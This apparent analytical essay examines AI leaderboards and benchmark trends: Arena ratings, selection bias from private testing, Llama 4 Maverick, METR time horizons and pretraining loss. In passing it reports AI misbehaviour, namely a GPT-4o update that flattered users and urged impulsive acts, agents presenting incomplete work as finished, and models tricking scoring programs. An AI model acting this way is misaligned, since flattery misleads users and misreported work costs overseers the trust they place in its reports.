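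On 18 November, Arena began anchoring its scores to a set of established models, so a model's score no longer drops just because the field's average rises. It also split the leaderboard into an overall Agent Arena Index and six narrower ones for areas such as coding, chat and knowledge work. The new scores look like arena ratings but come from session results rather than battles, so a 100-point lead on one of these indexes does not mean a 64% chance of winning a vote. Visitors can also switch to the raw signal scores.

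### The same models in chat and in agent work

Agent Arena agrees with ECI on two comparisons where ECI and Text Arena disagree. ECI puts GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 well above Claude Opus 4.6, while Text Arena puts Sol below Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 about level with it. In mid-August, Arena (2026) listed Fable 5 second on Agent Arena at +12.01%, Sol fourth at +10.86% and Opus 4.6 thirteenth at +6.89%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Opus 4.6, because the August list gives a version without the "High" reasoning setting, but that version was also ahead of Sol on Text Arena.

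The next table compares the newest models on Text Arena and on a narrower leaderboard, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers coding work in Agent Mode. Both sets of results are from 22 November, and the last column shows one of the signals used in the index.

| Model | Text Arena | Coding Index | Task Completion in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8th (1,502) | 1st (1,487) | 2nd (1,338) |
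| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3rd (1,512) | 4th (1,327) | 4th (1,303) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5th (1,507) | 5th (1,315) | 8th (1,276) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | below 15th | 6th (1,313) | 7th (1,277) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1st (1,527) | 7th (1,291) | 6th (1,293) |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | below 15th | 8th (1,279) | 5th (1,298) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9th (1,502) | 10th (1,263) | 11th (1,243) |
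| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2nd (1,520) | below 15th | 15th (1,229) |

OpenAI's GPT-6 series models hold six of the top 15 places on the Coding Index, but the company has none of the top 15 on Text Arena. Its low ranking in chat therefore does not extend to people who use its models for programming.

Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have the same rating on Text Arena, but 5.2 is 224 points higher on the Coding Index. Visitors who only chat with the models would see no progress, even though the newer version gives clearly better results on coding jobs.

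Fable 5.2 leads the next model on the index, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5, by 107 points, but on Task Completion it is only four points ahead of Opus 5.5 and eight behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, also from Anthropic. Most of its lead on the index must therefore come from the other signals, such as praise, steerability and reliable use of commands. Its median coding task took an hour and cost $33.11, compared with 19 minutes and $5.53 for GPT-6.2 Astra. On Text Arena, Fable 5.2's median task cost $0.24, so a typical chat leaves much less room for the extra work that helps it in coding.

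The Coding Index does not always match benchmark results, however. Gemini 4 Argon ties with GPT-6 Astra for the highest ECI score and is second on Text Arena, but it is outside the top 15 on the Coding Index. The index covers only one kind of work, and a generally strong model may not be among the best coding agents.

### Differences other than difficulty

Random assignment allows fair comparisons between models within Agent Arena, but not between Agent Arena and Text Arena. People who hand over an hour's work may be more experienced than those who ask a quick question, and they have a stronger reason to check the result. Wider gaps between models in Agent Arena could therefore come from its users as well as from harder tasks.

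Agent results also depend on the harness, the software through which a model uses its tools. Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness on coding tasks and found that the choice could change the cost a lot even when success rates were similar. A model that suits Arena's harness could therefore rank higher there than it would elsewhere. Text Arena is much less affected, because a chat model needs few tools.

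The signals replace one kind of human judgement with several, though one of them, Bash Reliability, involves hardly any. It depends on whether commands fail, which an AI judge decides, so a model could improve on it without users noticing a difference. The signals that do depend on users miss some failures, even when those users are doing real work. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished. When it revised its separate Alignment Index in November 2026, it stopped relying on users' objections and had AI judges review every sampled session in full. According to Releasebot, measured failure rates generally rose, partly because the judges caught failures that users had not reported, although Arena also changed what some categories covered.

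Text Arena came close to testing the role of prompts in May 2026, when it began counting votes from interrupted chats, whose prompts are longer and harder and more often involve coding. If easy prompts were the main reason for the small gaps, the new votes should have widened them. But the top rating was almost the same in September as in February, even though Anthropic released Fable 5 in between. The new votes may have been too small a share of the total to have a noticeable effect. If they were not, the stable top rating suggests that harder prompts alone do not restore the earlier pace, and that the larger gaps on Code Arena and Agent Arena also depend on people being able to try out the result.

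## Training and selecting models to win votes

A developer can raise a model's arena rating by training it to give answers voters like, or by testing many versions and releasing the most popular one. Neither method necessarily makes the model better at mathematics, coding or other benchmark tasks. If developers did more and more of this until mid-2025 and then stopped increasing it, ratings would have risen quickly and then more slowly, even if capability grew steadily.

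### Private tests before release

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names, and before 2025 few outsiders knew how much developers did this. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site using data on about 2 million battles, covering 243 public models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in unusually few battles.

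Arena's published data left out the private tests, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles themselves between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta was about to release Llama 4, so its count may have been higher than usual. The counts are approximate, because models can misidentify themselves and the researchers could not determine who made another 14.

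The top-ranked model also changed faster than companies could plausibly have built new ones. A Gemini model took first place on November 14, 2024, a version of GPT-4o replaced it on November 20, and another Gemini model took the lead on November 21. Singh and colleagues infer that developers were testing several versions at once.

Some models appeared in far more battles than others. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google were each in about 34% of the battles the researchers collected, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Each daily figure comes from only 100 to 200 battles. Extra battles make a rating more precise and give the developer more of Arena's prompts to learn from, but they do not in themselves raise the rating. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data, Google received 19.2%, and all 83 open-weight models, whose parameters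 anyone can download, received 29.7% between them.

By spring 2025, Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. After a model is removed, its results on older prompts stay in the data, and the Bradley-Terry fit treats them as if they came from current prompts. A simulation with four models and two kinds of task found that the final ranking changed when one model was removed halfway through, as the second kind of task became common. Comparisons between today's leaders and models from 2023 may contain some error of this kind.

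### Why the best of many versions gets an inflated rating

Suppose a developer tests several identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,400. After 3,000 votes on each copy, each measured rating has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{3000}$, or 6.3 points. Any one copy is as likely to score too low as too high, but the higher of two scores will average about 1,404, and the highest of ten about 1,410. A developer that tests ten copies and publishes only the highest score therefore gains about ten points on average, even though the copies are equally good.

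Real versions differ. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, their measured ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2 + 6.3^2}$, or about 21 points. The version with the highest measured rating out of ten then averages 32 points above the mean. About three of those points come from luck and would disappear with new votes, but the other 29 would remain because voters do prefer that version.

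| Versions tested | Average gain if identical | Average gain if they differ | Part of that gain that new votes would confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 12 points | 11 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points | 29 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 42 points | 38 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 47 points | 43 points |

Singh and colleagues use a rougher formula that gives slightly larger gains, about 18 points for 50 identical versions and 56 for 50 that differ by this much. They also tried the strategy on Arena. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The confidence intervals extended about 20 points or more in each direction, so chance easily explains the gap between the identical copies and may explain part of the gap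 between the different versions.

Developers can also benefit from luck without private testing, by publicly submitting copies of a model. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that this can improve a developer's chance of ranking first, even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Each copy gets its own votes, which gives the developer another chance at a lucky score. When they wrote, the model in first place beat the one in 20th only 58% of the time, so small errors could move a model several places. They propose asking developers to rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models concerned would get the lowest of their scores, which would remove most of the benefit of submitting copies.

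Copies of a model would not help in the same way on a fixed benchmark, because they answer the same questions and mostly make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related versions of a model need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the versions are.

### Training on arena data

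Singh and colleagues also tested whether data from Arena helps a model win. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's mix of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding data. Each version answered 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a test made from difficult Arena prompts, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

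| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% equals about 200 rating points, and three-quarters of the gain came from the first 30% of arena data. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains were specific to arena-style prompts. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a model learns most of the facts in MMLU before fine-tuning, and the test would not detect an improvement in following instructions or explaining things clearly.

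Some of the benefit could come from repeated prompts. Cohere's models received about 197,000 single-prompt conversations from Arena. A fifth of these were duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Arena's filter for repeated prompts should reduce this advantage.

A leading developer would probably gain much less than 200 points, because its model would already answer such prompts well. However, the researchers did not try to find the best training settings, and large developers have far more preference data.

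### Arena's reply and its present rules

In its reply, Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies test more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, and took this as a sign that only some developers knew they could test models privately.

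Part of the argument about data was over which models count as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The audit's figures of 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's total.

The two sides also nearly agree on how much a developer can gain from luck alone. In Arena's simulation with real battle data, the gain from testing 50 identical versions was about 11 points after 3,000 votes, close to the 14 calculated above. They disagree about the gain when versions differ. An early form of the audit's simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from 20 versions. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, replied that this number depended entirely on how much variation between versions the researchers had assumed. The revised simulation gives about 50 points, although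 a summary in the paper still gives 100 points from ten versions. Arena also argues that the gain from picking a better version is legitimate, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

That is a fair defence of the rating as a measure of what voters prefer, but a weaker one if the rating is meant to track general capability, because the version voters like best may not be the most capable.

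Arena also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen the test because its rankings closely match Arena's, but a model trained on arena data might still not gain as much with real voters.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that Arena's reply did not answer one criticism. Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, but the developer can still choose that model by its private score. Willison wanted the leaderboard to show how many versions each company had tried and their scores. Singh and colleagues still presented private testing and selective reporting as their first finding at NeurIPS later in 2025.

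The present rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allow developers to test several versions and see the results privately. Arena then removes the anonymous model from the site. The audit had recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time, and the policy does neither. Besides the "preliminary" label on scores from anonymous tests, it includes these safeguards:

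- A developer that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release.
- Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if the released version turns out to be different.
- Arena keeps a public list of retired models.

New votes correct for the inflation that comes from luck. If Arena collects as many new votes as there were test votes, combining the two sets halves the inflation, and using only the new votes removes it. New votes do not remove the gain from choosing or training a version that voters like. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that any leaderboard that relies on the Bradley-Terry model is vulnerable to manipulation, so even impartial rules would not fully prevent it.

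### Llama 4 Maverick

The rule about identical models followed a dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta released the model in April 2025 and advertised an Arena rating of 1,417, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But the model on Arena was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released.

Arena published more than 2,000 battles involving Meta's experimental model, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its own policies. Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, whereas the experimental version had ranked second.

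Style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so voters must have liked more about it than length and formatting. The Decoder cautions that many models had similar ratings, so a fall of 30 places may overstate the difference between the models.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that ranked near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. Meta did not publish a full set of benchmark results for both versions, so we can't be sure they were equally capable. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the company had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

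### GPT-4o and the pull of user approval

In the same month, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that users had liked in testing but that the company soon decided was a mistake. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The update, which reached all users on 25 April, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

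OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them, and the model learned to agree more. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

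Automated tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive results. It began withdrawing the update three days later. It first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

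An arena vote is also short-term feedback, because the visitor chooses within minutes and never reports whether the advice worked. But OpenAI did not mention an arena rating for the withdrawn update in its account, so we can't tell from this episode how Arena's voters would have judged it.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025, citing people who worked on the original GPT-4o, that OpenAI had trained early versions of the model heavily on ChatGPT users' choices between pairs of answers (Sam Schechner and colleagues, reposted by Low (2025) as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). The company collected these choices millions of times a day. The early versions improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but one did far better than expected when OpenAI put it on Arena anonymously. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and topped the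 Arena leaderboard with a record score.

This is the most direct evidence that training for approval raised the top arena rating, though it comes from unnamed employees. It also suggests that OpenAI did not need Arena's data to do well there, because ChatGPT provided much more data of the same kind.

### How much of the trend this could explain

Optimising for votes changes how fast frontier ratings rise only while its effect is growing or shrinking. If it added 40 points to every leading model, the gaps between successive leaders would stay the same. But suppose its effect grew by 40 points between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, and then stopped growing. It would have added about 37 points a year to the pace in that period and nothing afterwards. Measured on a single scale, the pace fell from 85–100 points a year to 50–60, so the end of that growth could by itself account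 for most or all of the slowdown.

Nobody has measured the effect across successive leaders, but OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o suggest that 40 points is realistic. By early May 2025, the company had released five major updates, which it describes as "focused on changes to personality and helpfulness". On the November 2026 leaderboard, the original GPT-4o is rated about 1,350, and the March 2025 version, a few places below Gemini 2.5 Pro, is rated about 1,435. The updates therefore added about 85 points in ten months, close to the frontier's pace at the time. Some of that gain may reflect better reasoning or knowledge, and both ratings are estimated from the models' ranks.

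Testing more versions could not have kept ratings rising for long. In the calculation above, going from one version to 10 adds 32 points, but going from 10 to 50 adds only 15 more. Training on preferences may also have diminishing returns once every leading developer does it well, although no one has measured this directly.

After April 2025, OpenAI reduced its reliance on user approval. The Wall Street Journal reports that the company adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it described the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, and many users complained that it was cold. GPT-5 ranks below the March 2025 version of GPT-4o on Text Arena but well above it on expert prompts. We would expect these rankings if OpenAI had given up some popularity in chat while making the model more capable.

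Zuckerberg also said in the interview that Meta would judge its models mainly by how people used its products, because benchmarks such as Arena were easy to game. This plan would move Meta away from Arena, but not towards coding or agents.

Developers' statements provide little evidence of a shift from chat to coding and agents. The Wall Street Journal describes a long-running conflict inside OpenAI between product leaders, who wanted more resources for ChatGPT, and researchers, who preferred reasoning models that did less for everyday requests such as drafting an email. The company's chief scientist had pushed hard for reasoning models since 2024. The account is consistent with a shift of effort away from what arena voters reward, but it concerns one company and relies largely on unnamed sources.

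At the end of 2025, OpenAI's stated priorities moved in the opposite direction. After Google's Gemini 3 overtook its models on Arena, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. In a memo, he called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like Arena's. He also asked staff to delay work on AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told Fortune (2025) that the alert would speed up improvement in "focus areas within the models", but he did not name those areas in the reported remarks.

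Almost a year later, no OpenAI model was in Text Arena's top 15. If training priorities were the main reason for the company's low ratings, a determined push should have raised them within a few releases. The push may not have lasted, since Altman planned to end the code red after a release in January 2026. Executives also hoped that GPT-5.2, released during the code red, would appeal especially to coding and business customers. Or OpenAI may have been unwilling to use feedback as heavily as it had with GPT-4o.

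Even a clear change in OpenAI's priorities would not explain why the top rating slowed, because another developer could have taken the lead by training harder for votes. Most of the leading companies would have to have shifted their priorities, and there is little comparable evidence about Anthropic or Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of Fable 5.1 on Arena's Coding Index but not on Text Arena. That would fit a focus on coding, but a company that worked equally hard on both could get the same result if chat voters had become harder to impress. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is near the top of both ECI and Text Arena, so a model can score high on benchmarks and still win votes.

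## How far the benchmark trends can be trusted

Companies can train models to score well on benchmarks, just as they can train them to win votes. Programs can check the answers to most of the tasks behind ECI and METR's time horizons, and companies use the same kind of check to train reasoning models. The benchmark trends could therefore be steep because models are improving quickly at tasks that programs can check, while improving more slowly at other tasks.

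### Why checkable tasks may improve fastest

In reinforcement learning on a verifiable task, the model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code. A program compares each answer with the known result, or runs the code against tests, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the approaches that succeeded. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can run the process on a huge scale. No such program can check a eulogy or advice about a difficult colleague. Developers can train on people's ratings of those answers, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up button, but an answer can be rated more highly without being better.

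Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a program can score, because expert judges are slow and expensive. The tasks that are easiest to measure are therefore often the easiest to improve on. Epoch AI raises this concern about its own finding that progress accelerated, since developers have explicitly targeted mathematics and programming.

The size of the distortion depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose scores on all tasks once improved by 6 points a year, and then improvement on checkable tasks sped up to 16 points a year while the rest stayed at 6. An index that gave checkable tasks 80% of the weight would now rise by 14 points a year, while a person whose work was 20% checkable would see a rise of 8. These weights are invented, but the index's rates of 6 and then 14 match ECI's slopes before and after reasoning models, so a speed-up confined to checkable tasks could produce a trend like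 ECI's.

The timing of the acceleration also points to reinforcement learning. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist recently separated the ECI trend by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Neither company sped up twice. Some people attribute the later change to coding agents that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. The Anthropic data are sparse, however. The company also released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so this explanation works only if it greatly expanded reinforcement learning some time after that.

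### WeirdML V2, the test that did not speed up

Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures, while models improved at a constant pace on the fourth, WeirdML V2. In this test, models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI measured the trend after rescaling the accuracy on each question so that random guessing counted as zero and the highest achievable accuracy as one. For example, if guessing gives 10% and the ceiling is 90%, a raw accuracy of 70% becomes (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75.

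Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on models working under such tight limits. The other possible reason is that the record from before reasoning models is short, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

If the training explanation is right, being able to check a task automatically is not enough for models to improve faster at it. A program scores the code in WeirdML automatically, so developers could train on similar tasks, but faster improvement would depend mainly on whether they have done so. Benchmark gains would then carry over less well to unfamiliar settings, even within programming. However, a single test with such a short record is weak evidence for this, and separating the two reasons would require a longer series of results from unfamiliar tests.

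### How few tasks set the time horizon

The best models' time horizons rose through the one-to-four-hour range during 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original set were that long. A model's results on a few tasks could therefore change its estimated time horizon a lot.

METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours. It failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which made the fitted curve fall earlier. There were only six of these tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic had avoided training on such skills because they are dangerous. The estimate may therefore partly reflect the tasks' subject as well as their length.

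The subjects of the tasks are also public, because HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, describes what each task involves. A developer could hire a data supplier to produce similar problems. It could also improve its score unintentionally by training for cybersecurity and machine learning, which OpenAI had said it was doing for its Codex coding models.

Small differences in success rate become large differences in time horizon. According to a comment on the post, o3 solved about 66% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. Their original time horizons were 94, 138 and 289 minutes. If all 170 tasks counted equally, solving eight or nine more would account for the doubling between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

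One of the researchers behind the original METR paper replied that the small number of tasks and the choice of tasks were among the top reasons people read too much into the measure. Other commenters defended the overall trend. One estimated each model's horizon using only tasks of about the same length, without METR's logistic curve, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so even an error of a factor of two barely changes the long-run slope. But such an error can easily change which of two successive models looks better, or whether progress appears to have sped up in the past six months. The post's author accepted that the choice of curve probably mattered little, but still considered the match between the subjects of METR's tasks and developers' priorities a serious problem.

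### What changed in version 1.1

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set to address the shortage of long tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily trick the scoring program.

| | Original set | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
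| Long tasks with times from human attempts | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The extra tasks made estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. Measurements of long horizons therefore depend mostly on judgements of how long people would take.

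The new task set also made progress look faster, because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. More than half of the tasks in version 1.1 were new or revised, and the estimated doubling time fell by about a fifth. The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval, but METR notes that the interval reflects how much the result might vary with entirely new tasks, so it should overstate the change expected between two overlapping sets. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it has no strict rule for choosing them.

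The software that runs a test can also affect the results. METR changed its testing program when it introduced new tasks, and compared the old and new programs using five models and the original tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old program. But METR found few differences on individual tasks, and it attributes most of the change in horizons to the new tasks and to chance.

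### Measuring models that solve almost everything

The larger set was soon too easy as well. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) reported that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval covers 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the recent pace. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and his colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

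An ordinary benchmark flattens when models approach 100%, whereas METR's interval widens. The longest tasks in the set took people about 30 hours.

Even at the low end of the interval, time horizons have clearly grown over the long run. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about 1,060 days later. Over that period, horizons doubled every 170 days if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, or every 106 days if it is 66 hours. Both rates are very fast, but the difference between them is large enough to hide or exaggerate a recent acceleration. Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

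Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's task set in May 2026, with an early estimate of at least 16 hours. In the following months METR had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, though it attributes such gaps to limited staff time and says an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

METR's November 2026 update uses longer tasks, which should raise the limit. But METR also says in the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and longer tasks make it much more expensive to time people for comparison. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take a month away from their jobs. Reported horizons of a working week or more are therefore likely to depend on estimated human times even more than the horizons for 2025 models do.

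### Doubts about the human times

Some of the times METR did measure may be too long. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and had about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It paid people by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest person on each task, so most had little reason to hurry. In recordings of short tasks, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster on their own code.

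A uniform error would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Witkin argues that the error may differ between short and long tasks. Specialists may save little time on a four-minute task but a lot on one that takes a newcomer two days. If they were twice as fast on four-minute tasks and eight times as fast on 16-hour ones, a rise from four minutes to 16 hours (7.9 doublings) would become a rise from two minutes to two hours (5.9 doublings). Growth would still be exponential, but the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 175.

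Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler later redid the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. This addresses the concern about random error from having so few testers, but not the possibility that specialists have a larger advantage on long tasks.

Models' training data may also have included some of the answers. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Of 35 HCAST task families that Witkin identified in the time-horizon set, 11 had public solutions and another 10 used public problems without published solutions. Memorised answers would raise time horizons, but they would make the trend steeper only if newer models had memorised more of them or if memorised answers were more common among long tasks. Witkin does not establish either condition.

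Witkin's strongest objection concerns what the tasks leave out, and METR largely agrees. A program scores every task, and almost none involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that a model cannot undo. METR scored each task longer than a minute for "messiness", a measure of such features, and no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. METR also reports that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. It has found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from very different starting points. Witkin concludes that the graph is beyond saving. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that time horizons show rapid growth in well-defined technical work, but that their values in hours do not transfer to ordinary jobs.

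### Do ECI and time horizons confirm each other?

Epoch AI found that ECI's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024 and that of METR's time horizons by 40% in October 2024, and called the two results consistent. Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence when their errors have different causes. If each measure has an error of size $\sigma$ and the correlation between the errors is $\rho$, the error of their average is

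$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

Combining the two measures reduces the error by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

ECI and time horizons share several sources of error. ECI uses METR's results, but this has only a minor effect. A larger problem is that both measures rely heavily on programming and other technical tasks that developers train for. Newer tests that suit reasoning models may also have steepened both trends in 2024.

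The dates of the breaks are also too imprecise to show what caused them. The estimated break in ECI came about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and the break in time horizons came a month after the release. Models arrive only every few weeks or months, so a fitted break can easily be off by several months, and both dates are roughly consistent with a common cause.

Epoch AI's mathematics index also accelerated, and it is a somewhat more independent check because METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. But some of the index's tests, including FrontierMath, are also in ECI, and mathematics is another main target of reinforcement learning. WeirdML V2, whose restrictions have not been a focus of that training, was the exception. Together, these results are good evidence of faster progress on the technical work that developers train for,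 but much weaker evidence of faster progress in general.

### Pretraining loss as another measure

A measure based on an earlier stage of training avoids both answer keys and voters. A language model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining, and only later learns from rewards. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

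$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is $e^L$, which in this case is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from better prediction, and that other methods mainly make use of it. Pachocki proposed that companies use perplexity to compare progress and set common safety limits. OpenAI published results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on private text from its own code.

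Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of ECI. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
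|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet their scores differ by up to 22 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. (Claude 3.6 is a common name for the October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored 12 points below o3.

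Better pretraining still seems to help. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. But o3's gain over GPT-4o was about twice as large, with almost no change in loss. Much of the rise in benchmark scores during 2024 and 2025 therefore came from the later stage of training, where developers can most easily favour checkable tasks. We cannot tell from this comparison whether that training made models better at reasoning in general or mainly at the kinds of problem they practised.

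Anthropic's index also differs from Epoch AI's. It uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and an unofficial page of notes about Epoch AI warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Faisal reports that each company also measures loss on different data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the loss curves are comparable. Even within OpenAI's data, a change in how the company divides text into tokens could explain some of the difference between GPT-4 and later models, according to the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase.

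### When the loss suddenly fell faster

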